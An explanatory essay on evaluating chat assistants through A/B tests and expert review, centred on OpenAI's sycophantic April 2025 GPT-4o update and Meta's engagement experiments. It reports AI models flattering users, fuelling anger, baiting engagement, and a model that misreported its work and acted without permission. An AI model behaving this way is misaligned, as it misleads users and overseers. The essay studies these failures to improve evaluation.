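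Which method is better depends on how a team works. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) calls planned looks at the results impractical for most online tests. Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, reply that product teams have deadlines, and that a method with no fixed end loses some statistical power by allowing for days after the test will have stopped. They tried a group sequential design on about 2,000 of Meta's experiments, including some that gave both groups the same version. The average length fell from 14 days to 8. However, they accepted a 10% false positive rate and didn't compare the design directly with an open-ended method.

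The design also corrects for users who return on successive days. A second day with the same people adds less information than a day with new ones, so treating the days as independent makes the result look too certain.

A stopping rule works only if the team follows it. According to Perini and colleagues, teams often keep a test running to see whether the guardrail metrics settle. Continuing a test after the rule requires abandoning the change gives that change extra chances to win by luck. Perini and colleagues propose having an automated agent end the test at that point, unless the test fails a data check that the team chose in advance.

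An AI agent should have less freedom when it analyses results. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) found in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* that an agent's tendency to help experimenters threatened statistical validity. They let the model choose which analysis to run, but ordinary code calculates every number and people decide whether to launch.

For the shop's four-week test, checking the results twice would be enough, once after the second week and once at the end. If the shop stops the test at the first check, it should treat the measured gain as too high, because a test is most likely to stop early when luck has exaggerated the effect.

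### Varying outputs, model updates and novelty

A language model can give two customers different answers to the same question, whereas a new button looks the same to everyone. This doesn't bias a live test, because each customer's outcome already reflects the answer they received, and the sample-size formula allows for the variation. Because answers vary, though, a few striking conversations are weak evidence of which version is better.

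The team should still remove the variation it can control. *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (2026), a plan for a study of programmers, holds constant the prompt templates, the model endpoint and the temperature, which controls how much the answers vary. A product team can likewise keep the model constant by requesting a dated version instead of "latest".

Some providers may change a model during the test anyway. If the change affects both groups at once, the comparison remains fair, but the result combines the new tone's effects on two different models. The shop can report the periods before and after the change separately. If the change affects only one group, the shop should restart the test. To help detect unannounced changes, it could run a small fixed set of requests every day and compare the scores.

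Novelty can make an effect fade. Regular users may explore a new version out of curiosity, or do badly at first because they were used to the old one. To check for this, the team can plot the difference between the groups by the number of days since each user first saw the new version, and look separately at users who never used the old one. Novelty matters little for a refund assistant that most customers use once a year. For a writing assistant that people open every day, results after eight days could differ considerably from results after two months, so the team has reason to run the test longer than the statistics require.

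### Personalised answers

Chat products increasingly adapt to stored information about each user, which most offline tests ignore. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and return the answers. They also sent the same prompts to the underlying models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no user history.

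On all nine requests for recommendations, the models' answers varied more in users' accounts than without a history. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without a history and 35% of the time in users' accounts. On one medical question with four options, users received all four answers.

The study doesn't show how often personalisation makes answers worse. Wang and colleagues chose factual questions that the models already answered inconsistently, and both models are now old. The chat products may also have used different instructions from the bare models, so personalisation may not explain the whole gap.

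Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler substitute for real accounts, which is to give the model a description or chat history of an invented user. Across ten such users, scores on 514 knowledge questions varied by about 3.7 points, the gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. A short user description produced at least as much variety in recommendations as real accounts did. This variety doesn't show that the invented users are realistic, but a team could add a few dozen of them to its test suite to catch answers that never appear in a blank session.

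Random assignment balances users' histories between the groups. The comparison is still unfair if the old version can use months of stored preferences and the new one starts with none, so both should start with the same stored information. This information can also carry the effects of one test into the next. For example, if a friendlier assistant saves a note during a test that a customer likes jokes, the customer may keep getting jokes after the test ends.

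### Which user measures show a benefit

A live test shows only which version does better on the chosen measure. The four most common measures differ in how closely they reflect the benefit to users.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit ratings | Whether users say they are satisfied | Few people rate, and they can't report errors they haven't noticed |
| Task completion | Whether users got what they came for | An assistant can complete a task that it should have refused |
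| Return visits | Whether people use the product again soon | People also return because the first answer failed |
| Retention | Whether people still use it after weeks or months | Habit, price and a lack of alternatives also keep people |

Ratings measure customers' opinions directly, but few customers leave them. If 3% do (an illustrative figure), 9,600 customers produce only 288 ratings. Detecting a rise in positive ratings from 80% to 85% takes about 1,000 ratings per group, which requires about 34,000 customers in each group. Anthropic also notes that the people who give feedback are self-selected. If a version irritates some customers so much that they leave without rating it, its average rating could be higher as a result.

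Task completion is the best main measure for the shop because the shop can verify the result. The test also needs a guardrail on refunds that break the policy, or the more generous assistant will win. Completion is much harder to define when a user wants advice about a quarrel with a friend.

The meaning of a return visit depends on the product. A customer who writes to the refund assistant again within a week probably still has a problem, while someone who reopens a writing assistant may have found it useful. Retention is harder to raise with a gimmick, but it takes months to measure. An assistant may also have little influence on it, since a customer who buys another kettle next year may simply like the price.

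All four can reward an assistant that pleases people without helping them, as with the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users. The shop should have someone read a random sample of transcripts from each group without knowing which version produced them. Reading fifty from each group would take about eight hours at five minutes apiece, and could show whether customers completed more requests because the explanations were clearer or because the assistant promised more.

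### Meta's attempt to predict live results

Live traffic is limited even at Meta, where a single experiment takes seven days to produce a result. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath et al., 2026) tested whether an offline score could predict which versions of a conversational assistant would do better. It compared the score's predictions with the results of 489 live comparisons between a new version and a control, drawn from 27 experiments.

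The predictor works in three steps. First, each version answers 4,832 fixed requests taken from past conversations. A classifier then estimates from each answer how likely the user would be to return within six hours. Finally, a formula fitted to earlier experiments combines the difference in average scores with three other features, including whether the new version uses a model from a higher or lower capability tier. The predictor picks a winner only if the confidence interval around its estimate excludes zero.

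Li and colleagues measure success by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the predictor's calls that were right. Recall is the share of significant live effects that it called correctly. F1 is their harmonic mean, which equals

2 × correct calls / (all calls + all significant live effects)

The main test used 113 comparisons from eight experiments that ran after the researchers had fixed the formula. Of these comparisons, 68 showed a significant live effect. The full predictor indicated an effect in 75 and was right in 58, for an F1 of 81.1%. The classifier's raw score had an F1 of 34.3% and gave the wrong direction 31 times, while the full predictor never did.

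Most of the improvement came from knowing the model's tier. In the 35 comparisons between different tiers, F1 rose from 3.0% to 97.1%. In the other 78, which were within a tier, it rose from 63.0% to 66.7%, a gain that could be due to chance. The within-tier result is more relevant for most teams, including Meta, which uses the predictor mainly to choose between training checkpoints and system prompts, and these usually share a tier. Within a tier, 17 of the 42 effects it predicted were not significant in the live tests.

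The predictor also beat five other offline evaluators in use at Meta. The paper labels them A to E and describes them only as a mix of model-based judges and rule-based checkers. On a separate set of 157 comparisons, the predictor had an F1 of 72.4%, against 46.7% for the best of the five and 0% for the worst. The figures for A and B are approximate because the researchers took them from screenshots.

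Engagement was the target both in the classifier's training and in the live tests, so these results don't mean that the predictor recognises good answers. Li and colleagues warn that "engagement is not user welfare". They point out that people may return within six hours because the assistant was useful or because it wasn't, and that optimising for engagement could reward needlessly long conversations. A judge that did badly in this comparison might be much better than the predictor at spotting factual errors.

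Meta uses the predictor to choose which versions to test on live users, but still relies on live results and human review to decide what to launch. Few companies could copy it, because the researchers developed the formula using 552 comparisons from 19 experiments. They made the predictions before the outcomes were known, but chose how to analyse the results afterwards.

### Which changes merit live traffic

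A change is worth testing on live users when its value depends on how they respond, the likely harm is mild and reversible, and there is enough traffic to detect an effect large enough to matter. Changes to tone, answer length and when the assistant hands a customer to staff all qualify. Switching to a cheaper model that has matched the current one offline also qualifies, because customers may ask things that the offline test suite doesn't cover.

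Offline tests can settle whether a change works when the assistant's answers are either right or wrong. If the assistant miscalculates refunds on discounted goods, the shop should fix the error, check the fix with a program and release it to everyone. A live test would mean deliberately giving half the customers the wrong amount for a month. Offline review is also the right choice for dangerous advice, where experts can examine the risky cases directly, and for products with too little traffic for a live test, like the bank's credit memos.

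Some changes have effects too small to be worth testing on live users. Rewording one greeting might raise completion by 0.2 percentage points, and detecting that would take 960,000 customers per group, or more than seven years of the shop's traffic. If the new wording passes the offline checks and is easy to undo, someone should choose between the two versions without a live test.

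## When expert judgement and user tests disagree

Users in a live test can prefer a version that expert reviewers distrust. OpenAI faced this conflict in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, describes how the company reviewed the update. Offline evaluations covered maths, coding, chat and personality, while safety evaluations tested for direct harms. Experienced staff talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Finally, a small A/B test compared users' ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

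Offline scores for OpenAI's new model generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back because of those impressions alone, and it chose to launch.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call".

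Seven months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) added details from current and former employees in a New York Times report, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Engineers had built many candidate updates and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team that handled ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users.

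OpenAI and the employees who spoke to the Times differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the testers had identified the problem but had no way to stop the launch.

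OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. GG was one of those updates, but the company kept it because it didn't want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was the default for only a few days, so it probably can't account for most of them, and people disagree about how far chatbots cause such crises.

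### Why each method gave the answer it did

The offline evaluations used for launch decisions looked good because none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the launch process. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users, whereas a sycophantic answer harms someone who asks in good faith. Testing for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

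The expert testers had a written standard in OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and already discouraged sycophancy. But they had no rubric for grading sycophancy and no authority to block a launch over it, so they could only report an impression that conflicted with a long list of good scores. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, argues that AI researchers are used to trusting measurements over gut feeling, and that having so many measurements can make them seem complete. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was putting automated evaluations and A/B tests ahead of the testers' vibe checks.

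The user metrics rewarded agreement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a user who jokingly proposed opening a café for soggy cereal and was told the idea had potential. Someone with a serious but equally bad idea might have given that answer a thumbs-up, and would have learned of the mistake only months later. OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

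The A/B test was also a poor independent check because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn good ratings will probably earn them in a live test too, whether or not its answers are better. OpenAI believes that training on these ratings, along with other changes, weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Users may find flattery harder to recognise when it concerns their own ideas. Lambert quotes John Schulman, who helped develop the training of language models on human preferences, as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the request and judges the answer. This may also explain why the public reaction was so different from the test results. Someone told that their idea is brilliant may believe it, but people who compare answers online can see that the model praises everyone.

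Rare harms would have been hard to detect even with better measures. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.10% would take about 124,000 users per group. OpenAI also wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, and to act on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process and let some users try updates early and give direct feedback.

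OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports measurements of sycophancy, the problem the testers had complained about. On a fixed set of conversations, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a training signal for GPT-5. If the same grader produced the training scores and the test results, the model may partly have learned to score well with that grader. Blinded human grading of a sample could check this.

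For a later update, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations. By September 2026, OpenAI was also running an alignment evaluation that could block a model before its own staff used it.

The clearest sign of a change in practice came later that month, when OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more capable than its predecessors, but Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it was more often dishonest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. This shows that bad behaviour can now stop a launch at OpenAI. But the model had done measurably worse on tests, so the decision was easier than when testers have only an impression and users are happy.

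OpenAI also remained under pressure to please users. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year-end. In a later memo, Altman asked for "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. OpenAI told the newspaper it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

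In a test at Meta, user reactions conflicted with other scores. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would react to an answer with a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that gave this prediction no weight, a little weight or more weight, and compared them in a live test. Heart reactions rose by 9.7% with a little weight and by 28% with more. But helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further with more weight. Han and colleagues preferred the version with a little weight, even though it received fewer hearts than the one with more. They recommend checking the predicted reactions before a release, but only alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

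### Does A/B selection favour retention over help?

A company that repeatedly launches whichever version brings more people back may end up with an assistant that is good at retaining users but not especially good at helping them. People return to an assistant that solves their problems, but they may also return to one that flatters them or ends every answer with a tempting question, and a count of return visits doesn't show why they came back.

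Suppose a team tests five candidate updates at a time and launches the one with the highest return rate. Each candidate changes the return rate partly through helpfulness and partly through flattery. If the two effects are independent and roughly normally distributed, flattery's expected share of the winner's gain is

variance from flattery / (variance from flattery + variance from helpfulness)

Real improvements in helpfulness are hard to make, so suppose candidates' return rates vary by 0.5 percentage points (one standard deviation) because of helpfulness and by 1 point because of flattery. Flattery then accounts for 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the variance. The winner's expected gain is about 1.3 points, of which 1.0 comes from flattery. After five rounds, flattery would have added about 5 points to the return rate and helpfulness about 1.3. These figures are illustrative, but this drift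 could happen even at a company where nobody wants a flattering assistant.

There is some evidence for each part of this argument. HH did best on return visits and was sycophantic. At Meta, people who gave more heart reactions on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, and training for hearts made the chatbot's tone more bubbly. Too much of that training produced a chatbot that signed off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" to attract reactions. Some developers have selected for engagement directly. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, a 2023 paper, describes a companion chatbot that, for every message it sends, drafts several replies and picks the one with the highest predicted engagement.

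Lambert objects that the people who train models' behaviour at leading laboratories told him retention "isn't remotely on their radar", and he regards the GPT-4o episode as an error in training and evaluation. This is a good argument against the suspicion that OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose, but a weaker one against the possibility that it selected a sycophantic model unintentionally, because the people who train a model may not choose which version to launch. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the product by April 2025.

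A stronger objection is that A/B tests do little to shape a model, because choosing one of five candidates a few times a year provides very little information. Training on user feedback provides far more. The Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the preferences it collected. In the April case, training therefore probably produced most of the sycophancy, and the A/B test then failed to catch it.

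Flattery can also drive people away. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed it and stopped using the chatbot for anything except practical tasks. Return visits also often reflect usefulness, as OpenAI argues. None of this evidence comes from tracking a product through a long series of A/B-tested updates while measuring helpfulness separately, so the size of the effect is unknown. A company can find out for its own product by having people grade a sample of responses from each launched version for helpfulness and comparing the trend with its return rate.

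### When the testers are wrong

Giving expert testers a veto creates the opposite risk, that a few people's taste overrides what users want. Han and colleagues argue for relying on user feedback because experts who follow a company's guidelines may not share users' priorities.

The launch of GPT-5 gives some support to this concern. OpenAI made it less effusive than GPT-4o and removed access to the older model at the same time. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* describes the result as the largest user backlash in the company's history, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. When OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people. Their attachment shows that a change experts consider an improvement can take away something people value, though it doesn't show that GPT-4o was good for them.

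Experts may also mistake good manners for sycophancy. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) found that answers to moral questions rated as more socially sycophantic also showed more receptiveness, a way of engaging with other people's views that improves conversations between people who disagree. A reviewer who marks down every warm reply could make the assistant worse at telling people they are wrong. But in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training models to sound warmer raised their error rate by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user also stated a belief about the answer.

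Vague objections are hard to test, and hindsight makes them look more reliable than they are. People remember that testers were right about HH, but few remember the updates that felt slightly off and caused no trouble. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of updates have a serious fault, and that testers object to 80% of those and 30% of the sound ones. Of 100 updates, they would object to 8 faulty ones and 27 sound ones, so an objection would be right about 23% of the time. That is a high enough chance of a serious fault to justify investigating an update further, but not to justify abandoning it without investigation.

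### A procedure for conflicting signals

A sensible compromise is to let testers pause a launch but not cancel it. To make this work, a team:

1. agrees before the test which results can block a launch, and at what level
2. pauses the launch for a fixed time when a tester objects
3. rewrites the objection as a claim that could turn out to be false
4. has people grade a blinded sample from both versions for that claim
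5. applies the rule it agreed at the start

Suppose the online shop's friendlier assistant has raised the share of customers who complete their request from 60% to 62%, but two reviewers say that it "tries too hard to please". The shop could have agreed these rules before the test:

| Signal | Effect on the launch |
|---|---|
| More refunds that break the policy than the agreed limit | Blocks it |
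| Agrees with customers' mistakes over 3 points more often than the old version | Blocks it |
| A reviewer's objection | Pauses it for a week while people grade a sample |
| Higher completion rate or better ratings | Decides between versions that pass the checks |

A team can't list every possible fault in advance. If someone objects to a new one, the team should decide, before seeing any grades, how large a difference it will accept. Otherwise, people who want to launch can always say the difference is small enough.

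The shop's reviewers might explain that the assistant gives in when customers are wrong. The shop can then test whether the new version agrees with customers' mistakes about the refund policy more often than the old one does. When two versions sound alike, the team can first check whether reviewers can still pick out the one they dislike in unlabelled pairs. Someone guessing would choose correctly in 27 or more of 40 pairs only about 2% of the time. This check would be of little use to the shop because its versions have different tones.

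For the graded sample, both versions answer the same 200 requests in which a customer has misunderstood the policy. People who didn't write the requests then mark whether each reply corrects the mistake. The friendly tone will often reveal which version wrote a reply, but a factual criterion leaves less room for bias than asking whether the reply is sycophantic. These are the illustrative results:

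| | New version corrects the customer | New version agrees with the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Old version corrects the customer | 164 | 24 |
| Old version agrees with the mistake | 6 | 6 |

The old version agreed with 12 mistakes (6%) and the new one with 30 (15%). Because both answered the same requests, only the 30 requests on which they differed affect the comparison. With b = 24, c = 6 and n = 200, the difference and its standard error are

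(b − c)/n = 9 percentage points

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n ≈ 2.7 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 14 points, entirely above the limit of 3, so the shop should block the launch. It could then tell the assistant to stay friendly but correct mistakes, and test it again on new requests. If the whole interval had been below 3, the shop could have gone ahead with the launch despite the reviewers' dislike of the tone. If the interval had included 3, the shop would have needed to grade more replies.

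Grading the 400 replies at two minutes each and $105 an hour would cost $1,400. If the 2-point gain is real, a week's delay would also mean about 100 fewer completed requests among 5,000 weekly customers. For most products, resolving the disagreement is worth that expense and delay.

The sample has to include situations where the fault is likely to appear. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models are more sycophantic when a message is emotional, so the shop should include upset customers as well as calm ones. OpenAI noticed that stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, which is a reason to test some accounts with a history. Some faults appear only after many messages, so graders need whole conversations to catch them.

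The shop should also test cases where the customer is right. Otherwise, an assistant could get a perfect score by contradicting everyone. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study of sycophancy from November 2026, labels whether each user claim is valid, so its grader can distinguish justified from unjustified agreement. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training models to resist users' influence can also stop them from changing their minds when they should. If a customer correctly points out that the assistant misread an order date, the new version should admit the error at least as often as the old one.

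Sometimes the week ends without a clear result, or the reviewers can't explain exactly what bothers them. The default should then depend on the possible harm. A change of tone is easy to undo, so the shop can release it to a small share of customers and keep reading transcripts. A company whose users discuss suicide or delusions with its chatbot should keep the old version until it understands the objection. In either case, the team should record the objection and what happened afterwards. After twenty or thirty objections, it will have a rough idea of how often its reviewers are right.

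Comparing each version only with the previous one can also hide a gradual decline. If every update may be 3 points worse than the last, the fifth could be 15 points worse than the original version without breaking the rule. The shop should test each update against a fixed older version as well as the previous one. With such a test, OpenAI might have noticed that GG, the version it went back to, was already too sycophantic.
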